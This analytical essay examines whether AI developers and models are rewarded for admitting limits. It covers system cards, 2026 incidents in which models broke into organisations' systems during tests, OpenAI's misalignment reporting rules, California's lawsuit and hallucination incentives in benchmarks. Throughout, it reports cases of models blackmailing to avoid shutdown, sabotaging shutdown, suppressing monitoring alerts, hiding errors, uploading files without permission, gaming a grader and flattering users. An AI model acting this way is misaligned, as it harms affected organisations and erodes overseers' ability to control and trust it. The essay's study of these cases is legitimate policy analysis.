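The testers had designed the scenario to force the model to either accept shutdown or manipulate someone. The result shows that the model could choose blackmail in that situation, but not how often it would do anything similar in ordinary use. Like much of the content of system cards, this finding was more useful to researchers and regulators than to ordinary users. Goldman quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said that the people who need such information are "people like me" and a small minority.

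Anthropic also reported that in another test the model had alerted the authorities about use that it considered unethical. People on social media attacked the company for this "ratting behavior", and some pointed out that such results make users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Their comments don't show how many customers left or relied on the model less.

Goldman worried that the backlash would lead other developers to disclose less. That is plausible, but her examples of secretive rivals are from before the backlash, so those companies must have had other reasons for saying little. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model.

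Staying silent has also drawn criticism. An AI governance expert called Google's late model card "meager" and "worrisome". Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that Google had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new models, though the promise may not have set a deadline. For weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The criticism of Google probably reached fewer people than the blackmail story, because a missing document makes a much duller headline.

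### Did developers become more secretive?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they publish about their main models and about how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

The fall in scores exaggerates how much more secretive developers became. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. They also had to gather the information on six of the 13 companies themselves. In 2024 every company had submitted a report, and many had used it to publish information they had never published before. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

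Some of the decline was real, though. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used in training, but didn't in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Anthropic's fell by 5. Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did and more, so the headlines about blackmail don't seem to have stopped it from disclosing information.

Much of the index covers things other than models' limits, such as where training data came from. Developers tended to publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the test questions may score well on them but still do badly on a user's own questions.

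Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. The three top scorers, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. This fits the idea that business customers ask for such information and individual users don't, but three companies are weak evidence. The differences in score may also reflect how much effort each company put into its report.

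### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, developers had worse news to publish than the results of a fictional scenario, because AI models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations | Anthropic |
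| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet | UK AI Security Institute |
| 4 September | OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites | Outside researchers |
| 9 September | A Claude model had broken into a fourth organisation's system | Anthropic |
| 16 September | OpenAI's models had misbehaved in six further cases | OpenAI |

OpenAI's first disclosure seems to have made a rival more open, contrary to Goldman's worry. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days later, mentioned OpenAI's announcement, and encouraged other laboratories to review their tests. Developers may find it easier to admit a problem after a competitor has admitted the same one.

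Anthropic's first account left out the fourth case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company had used AI agents to search 141,000 test transcripts, and the agents missed that case. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported the Mythos 5 incident from its own testing. Anthropic gave its own account of the incident in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

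OpenAI was less open about what it now calls the wiki incident. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged not disclosing the episode the day after. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in.

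According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI defended itself by saying that the Hugging Face break-in had harmed another company's security, while the wiki incident had looked like a research finding. OpenAI also argued that neither it nor other AI researchers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment (a model acting against its developer's instructions or goals). The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed a European Union code of practice with reporting deadlines. But those deadlines apply to serious incidents, and posts on a neglected wiki may not qualify.

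### OpenAI's reporting rules

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, in which it promised to report such cases regularly and described six of them. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, list what the models did. Some hid mistakes or invented missing data. Others uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, or exchanged messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate. One model wrote instructions to ignore the developer's messages in summaries meant for its own later use.

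Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams decide what happens to it:

- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will report it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI will report it within 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, which will usually mean a complex case involving other organisations, disclosure will take longer.

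The most serious cases will probably need the larger investigation. OpenAI might therefore have no firm deadline for disclosing another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, though it says it may publish a first notice before an investigation ends. The company also decides for itself which cases to disclose. An employee it overrules can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company.

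A deadline helps only after someone notices the problem, and OpenAI may have discovered some of the six cases long after they happened. Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, 11 months before publication, but OpenAI says it observed all six in the last six months of that period.

The press again led with the most alarming detail. The Irish Times put the line *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) in its headline, followed by the news that OpenAI's systems had hidden errors. The coverage did make clear that the company had revealed this itself.

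### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026. His office then demanded information from OpenAI (California Office of the Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI. The California Office of the Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones, and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

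He uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He also cites OpenAI's November research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

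*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives two more examples. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The lawsuit also contrasts OpenAI's conduct with its almost ten years of warnings that AI could enable cyberattacks. Those warnings make it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

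But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of saying too little. He alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

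A company that published no frank reports would be more exposed to the charge of concealment, though a cautious company lawyer could conclude from this that every such report may end up in a lawsuit. Bonta's main complaint is about the break-in, which the victim could have made public anyway.

His charge of deception depends on a gap between what OpenAI promised about safety and what it knew. A developer could narrow that gap by promising less, which would leave its users better informed. But it might find it easier to look for fewer problems or write down less about them, which would leave users worse off.

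In June, before OpenAI disclosed any break-in, Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging harm to users. The Florida Office of the Attorney General accuses them of falsely assuring users that the product was safe and actively downplaying its dangerous errors.

### Was candour the cause?

Bonta sued OpenAI but not Anthropic, although both had disclosed break-ins, which suggests that disclosure alone isn't enough to bring a lawsuit. But the companies also differed in what their models did, what they had promised and perhaps how they dealt with investigators, so the contrast doesn't prove that candour is safe. Anthropic may still face official action, since Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies. Regulators would presumably want to investigate a break-in however they learned of it.

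OpenAI has also drawn complaints for what it didn't publish. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

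OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework and published the finding that Astra reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks. That was a serious admission, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had made a similar complaint about an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards in question weren't required because the model had shown no ability to act independently over long periods. It had also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. This admission gave critics a reason to doubt its conclusion.

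These complaints expose a weakness in the California law. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, points out that developers choose their own rules and must then keep them. A promise to give every model four ratings is much easier to break than a promise to "consider relevant risks," so the law may reward vague promises unless regulators also set minimum standards.

Sales show little sign of a penalty. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it disclosed the break-ins, about twelve times its revenue a year earlier. This rules out a collapse in demand but not a moderate loss. Revenue grew by about 47% from the previous quarter, after growing by about 144% the quarter before. If the disclosures had reduced third-quarter revenue by 5%, growth without them would have been about 55%. Nobody could detect a difference that small when growth varies so much between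 quarters.

To isolate a penalty for candour, researchers would need to compare equally serious incidents that differ only in whether the developer disclosed them. OpenAI's record allows only a rough comparison. The company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which led to a lawsuit, but not the wiki incident, which led mainly to embarrassment. Breaking into a company is much worse than filling a dormant wiki with posts, so the different outcomes are weak evidence of a penalty for candour.

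Incidents that stay secret are a bigger problem for such research. Suppose developers have 20 equally serious incidents. They disclose ten and lose 10 points of trust for each. They hide the other ten, but outsiders expose three, and the developers lose 20 points for each of those. Someone who studies the 13 known incidents will conclude that developers lose twice as much trust when they hide an incident as when they disclose it. But across all ten hidden incidents, they lost an average of only 6 points, less than the 10 they lost for each one they disclosed.

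An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could describe the same fictional company to business customers and vary only whether they learn of an incident from the company, learn of it from a journalist, or never learn of it. Comparing the first two groups would show whether customers respond better to a company that discloses an incident than to one that is exposed. Comparing the first and third would show what a developer loses by disclosing an incident it could have kept secret. The experiment could measure trust and purchases, but it couldn't show how prosecutors behave.

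### Laws that require disclosure

When a law requires every developer to disclose, none of them can gain an advantage by staying silent. Several such laws now exist, with different deadlines.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
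| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for some other serious harms | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, and the laws don't cover some incidents. In Fortune (2026), Johnston said that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover" the misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents that summer. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report loss of control mainly when it causes death or injury. Johnston wants lawmakers to expand the laws because voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

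Under SB 53, incident reports go to a state office, not to the public. The reports may help officials notice a pattern, but users learn nothing from them. Developers benefit because they can report an incident without attracting press coverage.

OpenAI's objections are mostly about how disclosure should work. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. The company wants to develop objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Such criteria would also make it harder for a developer to call an awkward incident a research finding. OpenAI also says that security and legal obligations can delay publication. These obligations are a good reason to withhold details until a victim has repaired its systems, but a weak reason never to disclose the incident.

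A reader commenting on Transformer's article raised the harder problem of how to share test results without leaking sensitive information to competitors or hostile states. Giving regulators the full results and the public a summary could reduce that risk. A duty to disclose can also discourage testing, as Polinsky and Shavell showed, unless the law requires the tests as well.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise that someone who meets certain conditions will escape a penalty or receive a smaller one. Aviation has used one for decades. US pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it within ten days to a system run by NASA normally avoid a fine or suspension. The promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

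A similar promise could make it worthwhile for AI developers to report incidents that they could hide. Suppose an incident would bring a penalty of $1 million if the authorities knew about it, and the chance that they will find out is 20%. Silence then costs the developer $200,000 on average, while reporting costs the full $1 million. In general, reporting is cheaper when

penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty after concealment.

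To make reporting the better financial choice in this example, a safe harbour would have to cut the penalty for reported incidents below $200,000. Without a safe harbour, the penalty for hidden incidents would have to be over $5 million. A combination of changes could be less extreme: if the chance of discovery rose to 60%, halving the penalty for reported incidents would be enough.

The calculation leaves out bad publicity, which a safe harbour can't prevent. One government's promise also doesn't bind other governments. A developer that reported an incident to California under a safe harbour could still face a lawsuit from Florida, an investigation in Europe or a claim from the victim. A wider promise would encourage more reporting, but it could let a careless developer escape the consequences of harm it should have prevented. One compromise would be to reduce penalties for developers that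 report promptly, while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators give developers more reason to report incidents, because hidden ones are more likely to be discovered. They have already revealed several things that developers had missed or not disclosed. Outside researchers exposed the wiki incident, and the UK AI Security Institute reported the actions of Mythos 5. In May 2025, days after OpenAI launched a website about its safety tests, the research group Palisade reported that the company's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow the shutdown.

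They can also check claims that users cannot assess. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of a policy institute, complained to Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Even a company willing to publish bad news can miss some of it, as Anthropic did in its first search.

The developer usually decides how much an evaluator may see. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate its break-ins. METR would have wide access to transcripts, including ones from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement was unusually open, but it was for eight weeks, and METR could extend it only with Anthropic's consent. If a law guaranteed such access, evaluators could also examine developers that would otherwise refuse it.

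## Do training and testing reward an AI that admits its limits?

Laws and outside evaluators can push a developer to publish bad news about its model, but the way the developer trains and tests the model has more influence on whether it tells a user "I don't know."

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The developer then trains it further, often on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer adjusts the main model until the reward model gives its answers high scores. Developers choose between versions and advertise the result using scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions.

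*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that the first stage of training leads a model to invent facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even when the training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to decline to answer instead, but the researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this.

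### Why guessing pays in an exam

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore raises a model's expected score even when it has only a 1% chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, while an answer with factual errors could get a 5 or 6.

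*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score in the first comparison was therefore due to declining to answer, not to a lack of knowledge. Guessing gave GPT-5-mini about 6 more right answers per 100 questions and 56 more wrong ones.

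### Charging for wrong answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. The tester picks a threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

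With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should answer. At 70% it would lose 0.2 points, so it should decline. (The 2025 preprint gives the cost as 2, a misprint that would put the threshold at two thirds.)

With this penalty for mistakes, GPT-5-mini's answers in the table would score −46 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's −210. Both models would have scored higher by declining every question, though nobody had told them that mistakes would be penalized.

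Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. How confident a model should be before answering depends on the use, since a made-up load limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up acronym, and a model has no way to infer the tester's threshold. They also want penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already advertise, because a separate test for false statements is easy to ignore.

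They tried this on four models with a simple way of reducing errors. The model answers each question twice, and declines if the two answers disagree. The table shows points per 100 SimpleQA questions without and with this check.

| Model | Wrong answers cost nothing | Wrong answers cost 1, unannounced | Wrong answers cost 1, announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
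| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy would leave it out. When wrong answers lost a point, the check raised all four models' scores, whether or not the researchers had announced the penalty. The penalty alone was therefore enough to change the developer's incentive. Announcing it also made the models guess less and score higher, even without the check.

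The researchers also report that the check helps when they tell the models that mistakes carry no penalty. But in that case they replaced the check with a procedure that picks the better of the two answers and never declines, so this result doesn't concern abstention. When they announced penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models still guessed far too often without the check and scored below zero.

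### When people do the grading

Human raters can penalise abstention more heavily than an exam does. Suppose they give a right answer a rating of R, a wrong one W and an abstention D. A model that wants high ratings should answer whenever

pR + (1 − p)W > D.

In the satisfaction ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected, wrong answers (W) scored higher than declining to answer (D). A model trained only on such ratings would score highest by never declining, even when its answer is certain to be wrong (p = 0).

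Raters would have to miss many errors, or not mind them, for this to happen. Suppose a rater gives 1 to an answer that seems right, 0 to one she knows is wrong, and 0.5 to "I don't know". If the model's answer has probability p of being right and she catches a share c of wrong answers, answering earns 1 − c(1 − p) on average. When she catches every error, the model scores higher by declining whenever it is less than 50% sure. When she catches 80%, that threshold falls to 37.5%, and when she catches half or fewer, declining never scores higher. As models improve and their mistakes become harder to spot, raters will need more time or expertise to keep the incentive the same.

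The argument also depends on ratings being all that counts in training, but companies describe their methods differently. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) lists correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and compliance with instructions among the things the company rewards. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank giving no answer below a right answer but above a wrong one. GPT-5-mini's many abstentions show that such training can work. But OpenAI acknowledges that combining several goals in one reward can push a model towards unwanted behaviour, and that models can become too agreeable when user preferences carry too much weight.

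### What reward models learned to prefer

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a public reward model on differently worded answers to questions about capital cities. The model gave plain statements the highest average score, 4.03. Emphatic answers such as "I'm certain it's…" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's…" scored lowest, at −1.86.

The human choices behind it showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the texts that people rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Some of this small gap may be justified, since writers who hedge often do know less. But readers seem to take even plain statements as confident. In a test with 25 people, participants relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. A model that has learned to drop its hedges will therefore sound sure even if it never says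 it is.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attached random confidence scores to two copies of the same answer. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. The researchers then retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics problems, this cut a small Llama model's average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.4 points, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

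The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. Stating more than 50% confidence raises the reward for an answer that is better than the recent average and lowers it for one that is worse. This penalizes confident mistakes, but the adjustment grows linearly with the stated confidence. A model that thinks its answer is probably better than average therefore gets the highest expected reward by claiming 100%, even if it is far from sure. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty is squared, which makes the model's actual confidence the best figure to state.

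These are small models from 2024, and companies don't publish their current reward models, so the results are better evidence of how overconfidence can arise than of how today's chatbots behave.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Ratings may also favour systems that tell people they are right. In the main experiment of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Hidden instructions told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title).

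People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers 9% better. They trusted its ability 8% more and its morals 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people read about disputes and imagined themselves in them, with broadly similar results. In one of these, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

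The experiments show that people prefer approval to condemnation, which is not quite the same as preferring flattery to honesty. In the live chats, the critical version had to condemn users whatever they had done, so it was no more honest than the flattering one. A candid adviser might have admitted a real limit by saying, "I've only heard your side." Nobody tested how people would rate that reply. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

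They also measured how common flattery is. In response to general requests for advice, eleven models endorsed what people had done or planned much more often than human advisers did. Weaker evidence comes from 2,000 posts where Reddit users had judged the author to be in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51% of them, but they had to choose between two verdicts, so random choices would have sided with the author about half the time. Without a matching set of posts by people in the right, this figure can't show a bias towards the user.

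### Benchmarks that penalise errors

Some of the testing has changed since Kalai and colleagues first criticized it. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of hard factual questions that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that declines to answer every question gets 0. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero at launch, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. In a 2026 ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

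Higher scores don't prove that models have become more likely to admit ignorance. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 mainly because of its extensive knowledge. It got 68% of the questions right, and its score implies that it got about 22% wrong, so it could have declined only about 10%. When it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three.

Counting only false answers would be no better, because a model can avoid almost all errors by declining to answer almost everything. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, was the tiny MiniCPM5-1B, which ranked far from the top overall.

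*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis has also put the benchmark into its main index, where it helped replace older tests such as MMLU-Pro. This comes close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a wrong guess now lowers a ranking that developers care about. But a penalty equal to the reward only discourages guesses that are less than 50% likely to be right, a threshold that is far too low for questions about drug doses.

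Other tests use questions that shouldn't be answered outright, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 sets of such questions to 20 models. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason step by step made them worse at it by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't report it in their output.

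Reasoning training probably rewards guessing, as exams do when a blank answer gets no credit. Developers use problems with answers that a computer can check, and a model that declines to answer gets no reward. The results in this section come from models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how well current models abstain.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding a model's candour separately from its answers. After answering, the model must write a confession that lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any doubts. A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In a blog post, OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where a culprit can turn itself in and keep what it gained.

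In one example, the model had to write a letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, apparently to fool the grader, and then confessed that it had not followed the word counts. In another test, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader that the model could trick. As training went on, the model's answers tricked the grader more often, but its confessions became more accurate.

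OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and 5.5% if it misbehaved in 80%. OpenAI says that most of the failures to confess came from confusion, not deceit.

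OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and points out that it reveals bad behaviour without preventing it. The method relies on the truth being easier to tell than a convincing lie. A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* thinks this is probably true today but won't be for long. When a more capable model reports that everything is fine, checking the report may be as hard as checking the original work.

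Confessions also go to whoever asks for them, normally the developer. They could help users if the chatbot included them in its answers, for example by adding, "I didn't manage to keep to your word counts." But if users rated such answers lower and the developer trained on those ratings, the chatbot would again have an incentive to hide its failures.

### Do business buyers want more candour?

The SimpleQA results for the two OpenAI models suggest why customers might prefer different models. GPT-5-mini gave 4.6 fewer right answers per 100 questions than o4-mini, and 56 fewer wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice for anyone for whom a wrong answer does more than about a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer may do less harm than that to someone settling an argument about an old film, but it does much more to a law firm that files an invented court case.

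Businesses are also better able to notice errors. They can test a system on their own past cases, keep records, and count the hours staff spend on corrections. A casual user who never learns that an answer was wrong has no reason to give it a lower rating. Business customers are therefore likely to reward candour more than casual users do.

Business customers may not reward an AI that admits its limits. The manager who buys the system may choose it by a headline score, and may not be the person who has to deal with its mistakes. Employees who rate the tool may dislike it as much as anyone else when it declines to answer. The policy researchers who used AVA mostly welcomed its "I don't know" answers, and the most transparent developers sell mainly to businesses, but neither fact shows that companies pay more for a system that admits its limits or keep it longer. A developer could test this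 by offering business customers two versions of one model that differ only in how readily they decline to answer, and seeing which version they renew.

Customers may not have to agree on one threshold. In the four-model test, models nearly always declined to answer more often when told that a mistake would be more serious. A quiz app and a pharmacy could therefore use the same model with different instructions. The pharmacy would still need to check the results, since all four models guessed too much when mistakes were serious.
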